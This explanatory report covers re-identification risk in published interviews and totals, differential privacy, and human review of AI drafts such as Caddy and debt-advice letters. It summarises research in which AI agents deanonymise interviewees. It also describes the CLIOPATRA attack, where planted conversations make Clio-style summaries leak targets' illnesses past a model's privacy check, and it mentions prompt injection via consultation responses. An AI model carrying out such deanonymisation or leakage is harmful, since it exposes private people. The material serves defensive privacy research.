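The report describes a real person, so at least one of the six midwives fits the last detail. The chance that any of the other five also fits is about 1%. This estimate assumes the details are independent. Adding that the midwife is a woman would rule out hardly anyone, because most midwives are women.

Ordinary details can identify someone when they are combined. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of an office where many people work in finance and many leave after 8 pm, but only one employee does both. A study by Latanya Sweeney found that a postal code, a date of birth and a gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population.

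To name someone from a unique combination of details, a reader needs a second source that contains both the details and the name, such as a local news story about a flood mentioned in the text. Finding that source could take a skilled investigator hours, and identifying most people was not worth that effort.

### Hiding each person in a group

One way to prevent this narrowing is to make sure several people share every combination of details. A table is k-anonymous if each combination of indirect identifiers in it belongs to at least k records. To reach k = 5, the city might change "58" to "50 to 59" and "midwife" to "health worker", and leave out the car. RAT-Bench's threshold of five people follows a similar idea. These changes remove detail, so a researcher studying midwives could no longer use the table.

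A k-anonymous table can still reveal private information about someone. If all five health workers in a group have depression, a reader who knows that a certain midwife is in that group learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers. Two k-anonymous tables can also reveal private information when combined. If the midwife attended two hospitals, and her groups in the two hospitals' tables have only one diagnosis in common, that diagnosis is probably hers.

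The publisher also has to decide in advance which columns could identify someone. An interview or a letter of complaint has no columns, and almost any remark in it might match something online.

### What AI models found in 2026

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had redacted some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used AI models with web search to look for publications that matched the projects scientists described. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tried to identify people from some of the same interviews, as well as users of Hacker News, a technology forum. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested all 1,250 interviews, plus 822 that an AI model had written about real people.

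| Test | Sample | Matched | Share of proposed matches that were right | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, real interviews | 24 scientists who mentioned published work | 6 (25%) | 6 of the 7 most confident | Under $0.50 |
| Lermen and colleagues, real interviews | 33 scientists who discussed past research | 9 (27%) | 82% | $1 to $4 |
| Lermen and colleagues, Hacker News | 338 users | 226 (67%) | 90% | $1 to $4 |
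| Wen and Li, real interviews | All 1,250 | 43 (3.4%) | Unknown | Not stated |
| Wen and Li, AI-written interviews | 822 people | 47% to 48% with the best models | 89% to 97% of confident matches, for six model set-ups | Not stated |

Much of the gap between 3.4% and 67% comes from who was in the sample. The Hacker News users had all linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, which is how the researchers knew the right answers. A model removed names, links and usernames before the test, but these users had never tried to hide their identities, so they had probably revealed more than a careful anonymous user would. Even so, the AI agent gave no name for 86 of them and the wrong name for 25.

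Of the 125 scientists, Li selected the 24 who seemed to discuss published work, so the six matches are about 5% of the total. Li checked the matches by hand against the publications. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with several authors may only narrow the search to a small group.

Nobody outside Anthropic can fully confirm matches in the real interviews. Lermen and colleagues also judged their matches by hand, and they rejected two of the agent's 11 because the transcripts contradicted them. Wen and Li kept a match only if the same person came up in at least three of four runs. This removes lucky guesses, but a model can repeat a mistake. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes a separate search of the 1,250 interviews that kept 53 matches, including some that only narrowed the participant to a small group. In both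 searches, about 96% of the participants stayed unidentified.

Wen and Li created their own interviews to get around this problem. They chose people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, collected facts from web pages those people had linked to, and had a model turn the facts into interviews without names. They knew who each interview described, but everyone in the sample had a public presence online. The 47% to 48% success rate therefore can't be used to estimate the risk for an ordinary member of the public.

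People in some occupations were much easier to identify than others. On average, the models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications together tend to fit one person, whereas an actor shares each film credit with a large cast.

People are also easier to identify when they write more. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's posts about films into two sets, then tried to match the sets. At a setting where 90% of its matches were right, their method matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Someone who sends one short comment to a consultation is less likely to be identified than someone who sends a long account of their life.

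AI models have improved identification most when the data is ordinary prose. Lermen and colleagues tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Their AI method found 45.1% of the owners with 99% precision. An older statistical method, which needs facts sorted into categories, found 0.1%.

### What masking names achieved

Wen and Li used Presidio to mask the names in 143 of their AI-written interviews. Before masking, at least one model had identified the person in every one of these interviews, and at least one still did in 85.3% of them afterwards. The average success rate across 12 model set-ups fell only from 75% to 62%, because the interviews still described a job, a project and a period of time.

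Replacing identifying facts with false ones reduced the average to 34%, but an organisation that publishes real testimony can't invent what people said. Deleting the most revealing phrases avoids this problem and was almost as effective, reducing the average to 35% while removing 2.6% of the text. The researchers trained a small model to find these phrases, using records of earlier identification attempts. Wen and Li say that this method still needs testing on other groups of people and against new models.

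Blocking web access would not have solved the problem. In the full set of 822, three models identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using what they had learned in training. Telling models to protect privacy reduced the success rate on the 143 interviews to 22%, but a publisher can't choose the instructions a reader gives a model.

### How two totals can reveal one answer

An organisation can avoid publishing anyone's words and give only totals. These can reveal a person's answer too, if a reader can subtract one from another. Suppose the water consultation publishes two figures for Margaret Okafor's district:

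- Of the 212 people who responded, 31 have a medical condition that requires a reliable supply.
- Of the 211 respondents who don't work in a school, 30 have such a condition.

Although neither figure seems to be about anyone in particular, a neighbour who knows that Okafor was the only school employee to respond can subtract 30 from 31 and learn that she has a medical condition. This is called differencing. A chatbot that answers questions about a dataset makes it easier, because a user can ask for both totals. A guardrail that checks each answer separately would not detect the problem.

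The simplest protection is to withhold any figure based on fewer than a minimum number of people, such as ten. The organisation would then never publish a figure about school employees alone, but a reader could still do the subtraction because both published groups are large. A reader can also work out a withheld figure from the rest. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. To prevent this, the organisation has to withhold a second figure or the total as well. Small groups then disappear from the report, although a consultation may particularly need to hear from them.

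Rounding makes subtraction less reliable. Rounded to the nearest five, 31 and 30 both become 30, and the difference disappears. But 33 and 32 become 35 and 30, and a reader who knows that the groups differ by one person could then tell that this person has a medical condition. Rounding also introduces errors of up to two people per figure, which are trivial in a total of 5,000 but turn a group of two into zero.

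### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect anything that an organisation publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the formal definition. A publishing method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record, and for any set of possible results E:

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The formula compares the probability (Pr) of getting a particular result when Okafor's response is in the data with the probability when it isn't. Neither probability can be more than e^ε times the other, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.1, including her response can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. If ε is 1, it can multiply the probability by up to 2.7.

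An exact total can't meet this definition because removing one person with a medical condition always changes the total, so the organisation has to add random noise. In a common method for counts, the typical error is about 1.4 divided by ε. With ε = 1, the consultation might publish 33 and 29 instead of 31 and 30, and a neighbour could learn little from the difference. With ε = 0.1, the typical error is 14, which makes a count of 31 almost useless but hardly affects a count of 20,000.

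The protection weakens with every new total, because the values of ε add up. If Okafor's response contributes to ten totals, each with ε = 1, the overall ε is 10 and the limit rises from a factor of 2.7 to about 22,000. A chatbot that gives differentially private answers about a dataset therefore has to add more and more noise or eventually stop answering.

Differential privacy also doesn't hide general facts. If the consultation shows that nearly every home in Little Wenlow lost its water supply, readers can conclude that Okafor's did too. They could have concluded the same even if she had never responded.

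### Clio and the tests of AI summaries

Consultation reports also describe what people said, and an AI tool can write these descriptions from thousands of responses. An early system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

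1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. A program groups similar summaries and drops any group with too few conversations or too few users.
3. A model describes each remaining group, again with instructions to leave out private details.
4. A model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.

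The minimum group size resembles k-anonymity, but the other layers depend on how well a model follows instructions. Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are hard to apply to such detailed text, so they tested the system instead. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by three research groups, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only descriptions and totals. Before publishing these, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users. The specialists identified nobody, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic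 plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) tested a more active attacker, who plants conversations in the data to make the system reveal someone else's. They added invented medical conversations to a set of public chats and ran their own copy of Clio on it. The attacker knew each target's age, gender and one symptom. With Claude models and about 1,000 chats, the attack found the right illness for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guesses based on the known facts alone. With 100,000 chats and five known symptoms, the attacker could confidently extract the illness of only 2% of targets.

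In this experiment, the attack extracted illnesses from 163 group descriptions across four families of models, and the model running the final privacy check flagged none of them. It often reasoned that the descriptions contained no names and that age and gender were common details. It judged each detail separately and missed what the details revealed together.

Anthropic considers such an attack impractical because an outsider wouldn't know the study's question or dates in advance, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and a human check. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and people they know could have this information. They also point out that the Imperial College audit didn't cover planted conversations, so it can't settle the question. Anthropic's argument would be much weaker for a public consultation, which announces its questions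 and closing date and accepts responses from anyone.

Differential privacy offers some protection against planted text. Urania, a system from Google researchers, has a model choose keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. A program adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes each summary from the most frequent keywords without seeing the conversations. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania that used Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right with ε = 25, compared with 100% against Clio. This is a practical improvement, but ε = 25 provides no meaningful guarantee, because it allows a single record to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^25, or about 72 billion.

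Evidence is mixed on how much Urania's privacy protection reduces the usefulness of its summaries. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the summaries cover noticeably fewer topics. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), a Google study that used the system, reports that evaluators preferred some of its summaries to ones written without privacy protection. These findings are compatible, because a summary can read well and still leave out unusual topics. Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each person, so it is weaker for someone with many conversations in the data.

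### Why the risk grows after release

The day after Anthropic released its interviews, Li reported the problem and suggested taking them down, at least temporarily. According to Li, the company replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by 8 January 2026.

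Someone who can't be identified from an interview today may become identifiable as more information is published. One scientist whom Li couldn't identify had described a project that was probably still under review at a journal. Once the paper appears, anyone can compare it with the interview.

The tools are improving too. On the same 143 AI-written interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, identified 42% of the people, and GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%. Some of that gap may come from comparing a small, cheap model with a stronger one. Even so, a publisher who had tested the interviews only with GPT-4.1 Mini would have badly underestimated the risk.

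The EDPB recommends reassessing anonymised data from time to time, but publishers can't recall copies of data they have released, so testing before release is most useful. Lermen and colleagues suggest checking whether AI agents can identify anyone in a dataset before making it public. If the agents can't, that is evidence only about current models and the information now online.

An organisation that wants to be able to change its mind later can publish totals and short summaries, and let approved researchers read the full texts on a system it controls. Wen and Li chose a similar arrangement for their own data. They withheld even the AI-written interviews, and are designing a service that will let other researchers run tests on them under controlled access.

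## How human approval before release changes the risk

A person who reads a draft before release may notice faults that the automatic checks missed. For example, a neighbour would recognise the harp teacher from Little Wenlow, and a tax adviser would ask the pensioner about other income. But human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they miss things too.

### A draft that only staff see

Citizens Advice helps millions of people a year in England and Wales with problems such as debt, housing and benefits. Trainee advisers with a difficult case usually asked a supervisor for help by chat. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, demand outgrew the supply of experienced supervisors, so trainees and their clients had to wait for replies. The charity's group in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built Caddy to shorten the wait.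 The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team, then helped develop it for other offices.

Suppose a client phones to ask whether her benefits will change if her adult son moves in. The adviser types the question into the office's chat software, and an AI tool called Caddy searches GOV.UK and Citizens Advice's guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments. If the supervisor approves it, the adviser receives the answer and any comments; otherwise, the adviser sees only the comments, according to the tool's documentation, *Introducing Caddy*. The adviser then explains the approved answer to the client, who never exchanges messages with the model. GOV.UK Chat, by contrast, sends its answers straight to the public.

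### What a reviewer changes

A supervisor can stop a wrong answer or correct it. If the draft leaves out an exception, the supervisor can add it in the comment box. A groundedness check would probably miss the omission, but a supervisor who knows the rules can work out from the question what the answer should include.

Review also keeps the public from prompting the model directly. Anyone who uses GOV.UK Chat can try to trick it into a bad answer. A Citizens Advice client can't, because only advisers type the questions, and they have little reason to repeatedly rephrase a forbidden request. The protection is weaker when a tool works on text that the public wrote. A consultation response can contain instructions aimed at the model, which will process them before any reviewer sees the output.

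Faults spread more slowly too. If a benefit rule changes and nobody updates the guidance, a direct chatbot will give the old rule to everyone who asks until someone notices. With Caddy, a supervisor has a chance to notice before each answer is released, and someone can then correct the guidance. Even if supervisors catch this error only one time in three, there is a 98% chance that they will catch it at least once in the first ten answers, assuming the chances are independent. This doesn't help if all the supervisors also believe the old rule, or if they reject the draft without telling the people who maintain the tool.

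A reviewer may know things that aren't in the tool's sources. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* describes a three-month trial at England's Department for Education, where a central team answers policy questions from regional officers. The AI assistant could not answer questions well when they depended on local circumstances, but it helped experts who knew those circumstances by finding the relevant parts of the national guidance.

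i.AI found a similar weakness in medicine. Its project page, *Building better frontline services*, describes a test of an AI system on 277 cases in which experts had reviewed a patient's prescriptions. The system detected every known problem, but it identified all the relevant issues and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. Its main difficulty was reasoning about the individual patient, rather than medical knowledge.

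A reviewer needs the missing information to catch an error caused by its absence. The supervisor who checks Caddy's answers reads the adviser's question but doesn't speak to the client. If the adviser forgot to mention that the son is a student, an answer that looks right to the supervisor may be wrong for this family. The adviser can ask the client, but a trainee may not know that the son's being a student matters.

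Approval also makes someone answerable for the output. UK organisations need official accreditation to give immigration advice, and a model has none. Asked about this in *Building Caddy* (Scottish Council for Voluntary Organisations, 2025), Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice said that Caddy doesn't give advice directly, because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates every response.

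Human approval works only if staff know whose job it is to check, because otherwise two people may each assume that the other has checked a text when neither has. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 39 social workers at 17 councils about AI tools that transcribe their meetings. The social workers differed widely on who was responsible for overseeing the output, according to *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026).

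### What review costs

A direct chatbot answers within seconds. Caddy's answers take about four minutes, and much longer if no supervisor is free.

The wait grows steeply as supervisors get busier. Suppose one supervisor can review 20 answers an hour and questions arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, the average time to get an answer back, in hours, is 1 ÷ (20 − questions per hour). That is six minutes at 10 questions an hour, 30 minutes at 18, and an hour at 19.

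Review takes staff time away from other clients. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports that 51% of the advice organisations that answered its member survey had turned people away in the past year because they lacked capacity. An extra check on one client's answer could therefore prevent staff from helping someone else. Caddy is a favourable case because supervisors were already answering trainees' questions, and approving a good draft should be quicker than writing a reply.

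Reviewers also see any private or disturbing material in the output. A letter about someone's debts may mention a divorce or a mental illness, which every reviewer of that letter would then know about. The organisation could replace names with pseudonyms, but then reviewers couldn't check that each letter names the right person. Disturbing material is a particular problem when a filter sends flagged text to staff, because a few people then read the worst outputs. Automatically blocking the most extreme categories would spare them some of it.

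Approval can also create false confidence. In an AdviceUK survey of UK adults, 47% said they would follow a free, independent advice service if an AI tool contradicted it, while 12% said they would follow the tool. A client is therefore likely to trust an AI-drafted answer more when it comes from an adviser than when it comes directly from the tool. But the client can't tell whether a supervisor checked the answer against the guidance or approved it within seconds.

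### Four ways to arrange review

An organisation can have people approve every output, approve only those a filter flags, read a sample, or review outputs after the public has received them.

| Arrangement | What people read before release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | Everything | Slow and expensive, so reviewers may hurry |
| Approval of flagged outputs | Whatever the filter or model marks as doubtful | Errors that don't look doubtful go out unread |
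| Sampling | A random selection | Removes few errors unless the organisation acts on what it finds |
| After-the-fact review | Nothing | The public receives the error first |

Organisations can move from approval before release to review afterwards as they learn how well a tool works. In the US state of Utah, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* presents the project as a way to relieve clinics of routine work. Under the plan described by the pharmacy benefits company Healthesystems, a doctor reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards.

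Giving up prior approval makes sense only if good evidence shows that few errors remain. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and Utah has started an independent review. The agreement rate could also overstate the AI's accuracy, because a doctor who approved a renewal without reading the patient's history would still count as agreeing.

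Flagging decisions for human review saves time only if the system flags selectively. Zach Boyd, who heads Utah's AI office, thinks Doctronic has been too cautious and has often sent uncontroversial decisions to doctors, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Flagging too few decisions is more dangerous, because a system won't flag the errors it makes with high confidence.

Sampling is mainly a way to measure errors. If a batch of 10,000 summaries contains 200 errors, a random sample of 200 summaries will contain about four of them. Correcting those four leaves 196. But if reviewers find all four, the organisation learns that about 2% of the batch is probably wrong, with a plausible range of 0.5% to 5%. It can then hold back the whole batch and fix the tool.

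Reviewing answers after release suits services where a wrong answer is easy to correct. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils and care providers, has used a chatbot to tell people whether it might be able to take their case. The chatbot had between 1,000 and 2,000 interactions a month. Staff monitored it daily but checked suggested improvements to its answers only once a week, so a bad answer could stay in use for days. People could still complain whatever the chatbot told them, and a person would review the complaint. But someone with a good case could give up if the chatbot wrongly suggested that the Ombudsman couldn't take it.

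### How many errors get through

A simple formula estimates what is left after a filter and a reviewer have both acted:

errors reaching the public = N × e × (1 − f) × (1 − c)

The number of errors that remain after filtering and review is roughly N × e × (1 − f) × (1 − c), where N is the number of outputs, e is the share that contain an error, f is the filter's recall, and c is the share of the remaining errors that reviewers catch. This is a rough measure of residual risk. It counts a misspelt street name and a missed court deadline as one error each, so an organisation may want to calculate serious errors separately.

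Suppose a tool writes 10,000 letters, 5% of them contain an error, and the filter catches 60% of the faulty ones. The filter stops 300 of the 500 faulty letters and lets 200 through. If it stops no good letters by mistake, staff have 9,700 left to review. The catch rates below are also assumptions.

Reviewers could read all 9,700 outputs at two minutes each, which would take 323 hours, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work for one person. If this hurried review catches a third of the errors, the other 133 reach the public.

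Alternatively, they could spend 97 hours reviewing the 970 most doubtful letters, at six minutes each, and send the rest unread. If those 970 contain 60% of the remaining errors, or 120, and careful reviewers catch 90% of them, 92 errors reach the public. Reviewers missed 12 of these, and the other 80 are in letters that nobody read.

The advantage disappears if the filter is bad at recognising doubtful letters. If the tenth of letters it marks as doubtful contains only 40 of the 200 errors (20%), reviewers stop 36 and the public receives the other 164.

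| Review | Errors stopped by reviewers | Errors reaching the public | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Hurried, all 9,700 letters | 67 | 133 | 323 |
| Careful, doubtful tenth with 60% of the errors | 108 | 92 | 97 |
| Careful, doubtful tenth with 20% of the errors | 36 | 164 | 97 |
| Careful, random tenth | 18 | 182 | 97 |

With these catch rates, carefully reviewing the doubtful tenth of letters lets through fewer errors than hurriedly reviewing all of them if that tenth contains more than about 37% of the errors. An organisation can estimate this share by having experts carefully read a random sample of all letters and checking what proportion of the errors fall in the doubtful tenth.

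The comparison is also a little unfair to careful review, which takes less than a third of the time. In 323 hours, staff could read a third of the letters carefully. Even if they chose those letters at random, they would stop about 60 errors, nearly as many as by hurrying through every letter. With any useful ranking to guide their choice, they would stop more errors than by hurrying. But nobody would have approved the other two-thirds, which may be unacceptable if the organisation has promised that a person checks every letter.

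The catch rate c must be measured on errors that passed the filter, because these are often harder to spot. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors the filter catches, but only a third of those it misses. In a test on all 500 errors, they would catch about 337, or 67%. With c set to 67%, the formula predicts that about 65 errors will reach the public, but the true figure is 133.

The mistake can also go the other way. A reviewer who knows the village will catch the reference to the harp teacher that a name filter misses. To measure c properly, an organisation should run the filter first, have independent experts find the remaining errors, and then count how many of those ordinary reviewers catch under their usual time pressure.

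An organisation can also lose the benefit of review by relaxing its other checks. If managers let the filter's recall fall to 40% because a person will read everything anyway, the filter misses 300 errors. Hurried reviewers then let through 200 of them, as many as the better filter would have let through without review.

The formula also leaves out errors that reviewers introduce. If their edits added an error to one in every 200 good letters, about 48 of the 9,500 good letters would become faulty. That would cancel most of the benefit of the 67 errors that hurried review stopped.

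### What the Caddy trial measured

i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial, which compared advisers who had the tool with a control group who did not. The results come from over 1,000 calls in which advisers used Caddy, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Stanford Law School describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices. Supervisors passed 80% of Caddy's responses to advisers without revision.

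Supervisors approved eight out of ten of Caddy's responses. Stanford Law School reports this as Caddy giving correct answers eight times out of ten, but supervisors can approve wrong answers. Suppose there were 1,000 responses and supervisors changed or rejected 200, all of which were wrong. If supervisors catch 90% of errors, there were about 222 errors and 22 got through. If they catch half, there were 400 errors and 200 got through. The approval rate is 80% in both cases, and it would be 100% if supervisors approved everything.

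To tell these cases apart, someone would have to recheck the approved answers without knowing the supervisor's decision. The published results include no such check, so they don't show how many errors supervisors approved. They also don't show how many errors supervisors made when writing answers themselves, which is the fairest comparison.

The evidence on speed is better, though the reports measure different things. The project's record, *Caddy*, states that the tool returned a validated answer in about four minutes. Stanford Law School puts the time before Caddy at 10 minutes. Newsio (2025), reposting a Sky News report, says that the average phone call fell from eight minutes to four. That average probably includes calls in which nobody consulted Caddy, because an adviser who waited four minutes for an answer could hardly finish the call in that time.

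Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem. Greater confidence is useful if the answers are right, since a hesitant adviser may send a client away to wait for someone else. However, an adviser who received a wrong answer that a supervisor had approved would probably feel confident too. The trial's published results don't include what happened to the clients afterwards.

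Control groups can be unreliable in such trials. In *i.AI's approach to evaluation* (2025), the team's evaluation lead describes people in control groups borrowing colleagues' laptops to use a tool on trial. The post doesn't name the tool. If this happened with Caddy, the comparison would understate its effects.

Some drafts in the pilot failed because Caddy could search only two websites, which did not always cover specialised benefit and debt cases, and because it handled vague questions badly. The team planned to add sources and let the tool ask follow-up questions.

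Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor, and the team began exploring this for experienced advisers. It also planned a bank of vetted answers that staff could use without further review, and that might one day support a public chatbot. In March 2025, Pearson defended the supervisor's role as a crucial safeguard, but said the charity planned to automate responses that were consistently correct.

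Caddy has since spread to more than 40 offices, with over 70 on a waiting list. i.AI's project page now says the tool sends responses for human checks "when needed". That wording suggests that reviewers now approve only flagged outputs instead of every output, though the page doesn't explain what triggers a check. It also reports a 90% approval rating from advisers, which measures how much they like the tool rather than how accurate it is.

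If Caddy now releases some answers unchecked, the missing figure matters more. A bank of vetted answers would repeat any error supervisors had approved, and nobody would reread the answer before it reached the next client.

### Letters after a debt call

The Money Advice Trust, a British charity, runs National Debtline, which advises people in debt. After a call, it sends the client a "confirmation of advice" letter setting out the adviser's recommendations. The Trust's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* (2026) acknowledges that these letters can be long and technical, partly because of regulation, and can leave people unsure what to do first. The charity therefore built a tool that uses the call transcript, the client's record and the adviser's notes to write a personal letter with the next steps in order of priority.

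Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports the results of two pilots with twenty advisers each. The advisers read the AI's letters and answered four questions about each one.

| Fault reported by the adviser | First pilot, 191 letters | Second pilot, 370 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Did not correctly repeat the advice | 27.2% | 18.9% |
| Left out something the adviser expected | 13.2% | 13.2% |
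| Included something that should not be there | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Had inaccurate or confusing language | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| None of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The tool improved between the pilots, mostly because it added less unwanted material. It left things out just as often as before.

Advisers also gave each letter a colour. In the final figures, 48.1% were green (fit to send unchanged), 44.6% were amber (an adviser could fix them in less than two to three minutes), and 7.3% were red (unsuitable even after a quick edit).

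These ratings describe how much work a letter needs, not how much harm it could do. Advisers found that 18.9% of letters misreported the advice but rated only 7.3% of all letters red, so at least one letter in nine contained such an error and still got a green or amber rating. A wrong date for a court hearing may take ten seconds to correct, but a client who received it could miss the hearing.

The adviser who took the call is in some ways the ideal reviewer. They already know the client's circumstances, so the review doesn't reveal those details to anyone new, and they can recognise an invented detail that would look plausible to others. But they are less likely to notice their own mistakes. The test in the pilots was whether the letter matched the advice given, so a letter that accurately repeated bad advice would pass.

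As with Caddy, the results include only the faults that reviewers noticed. The two to three minutes cover only editing, and the published figures don't include the time an adviser has to spend reading a letter to find out whether it is green.

The charity hasn't settled how much review the letters will need. Joseph (2026), its strategy director, writes in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* that staff must always review the outputs. But the charity's presentation says only that a live service will need "some level of human oversight", and lists the level as an open question, along with how good is good enough.

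At the second pilot's error rate, 1,000 letters sent without review would include about 189 that misreported the advice. If advisers read every letter and caught 90% of these errors, about 19 would remain. Reading only the letters the tool flags as doubtful would save time, but the charity would first need to show that the tool can identify the ones that are wrong.

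## How many errors reviewers catch, and which review designs help

If the Money Advice Trust's advisers caught only a third of the AI-written letters that misreported their advice, instead of 90%, the number reaching clients with such an error would rise from about 19 to 126 in every 1,000 letters. Researchers measure catch rates by giving reviewers drafts with known errors and counting how many they correct. The results range from about 20% to 82%, depending on the kind of error and the reviewer.

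### Doctors checking replies to patients

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, for example by drafting replies that a doctor edits and sends. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment in which Biro and colleagues tested this kind of review. They gave 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply, to 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics. Four of the drafts contained errors.

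Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One failed to recognise a possible blood clot, and the other treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

The physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

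Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. Anyone who counted edits as evidence of careful review would have overestimated how well these physicians were checking.

This was a small simulation in one hospital system, and the result depends on the four errors the researchers chose. A doctor who knows the patient might notice more. The physicians had a draft for every message, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors they would have made if they had written the replies themselves.

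### What a wrong suggestion does to an expert

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as the task requires. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the bias's size in medicine.

Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

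This difference overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with no suggestion, because part of it comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. But wrong suggestions can make people do worse than they would alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy below the baseline, while correct advice greatly increased it.

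People who have been taught about AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

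Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, those doctors scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Every doctor in the trial had received the training, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

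In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested whether people correct an AI system's mistake as readily as a colleague's. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work scored 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI system had. A list marked each of the five answers right or wrong, so the teachers could work out the fair score. In the version where the score was too harsh, four answers were right and the fair score was 8.

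When a score was too harsh, teachers' revised scores were on average 22% further from the fair score if they thought the original came from AI rather than a colleague. When the score was too lenient, the supposed source made no clear difference. The researchers attribute more than half of the effect to teachers crediting a harsh AI grader with more ability and responsibility. If benefits staff react similarly, they may be less willing to correct a tool when it wrongly refuses a claim than when it wrongly grants one.

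According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the teachers who deferred most to harsh AI scores were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. An organisation might easily choose such people to supervise its AI tools. However, each teacher judged only one invented case, and the experiment measured the effect of the AI label rather than the share of errors teachers catch.

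### When correcting an error takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the wrong figures themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same task.

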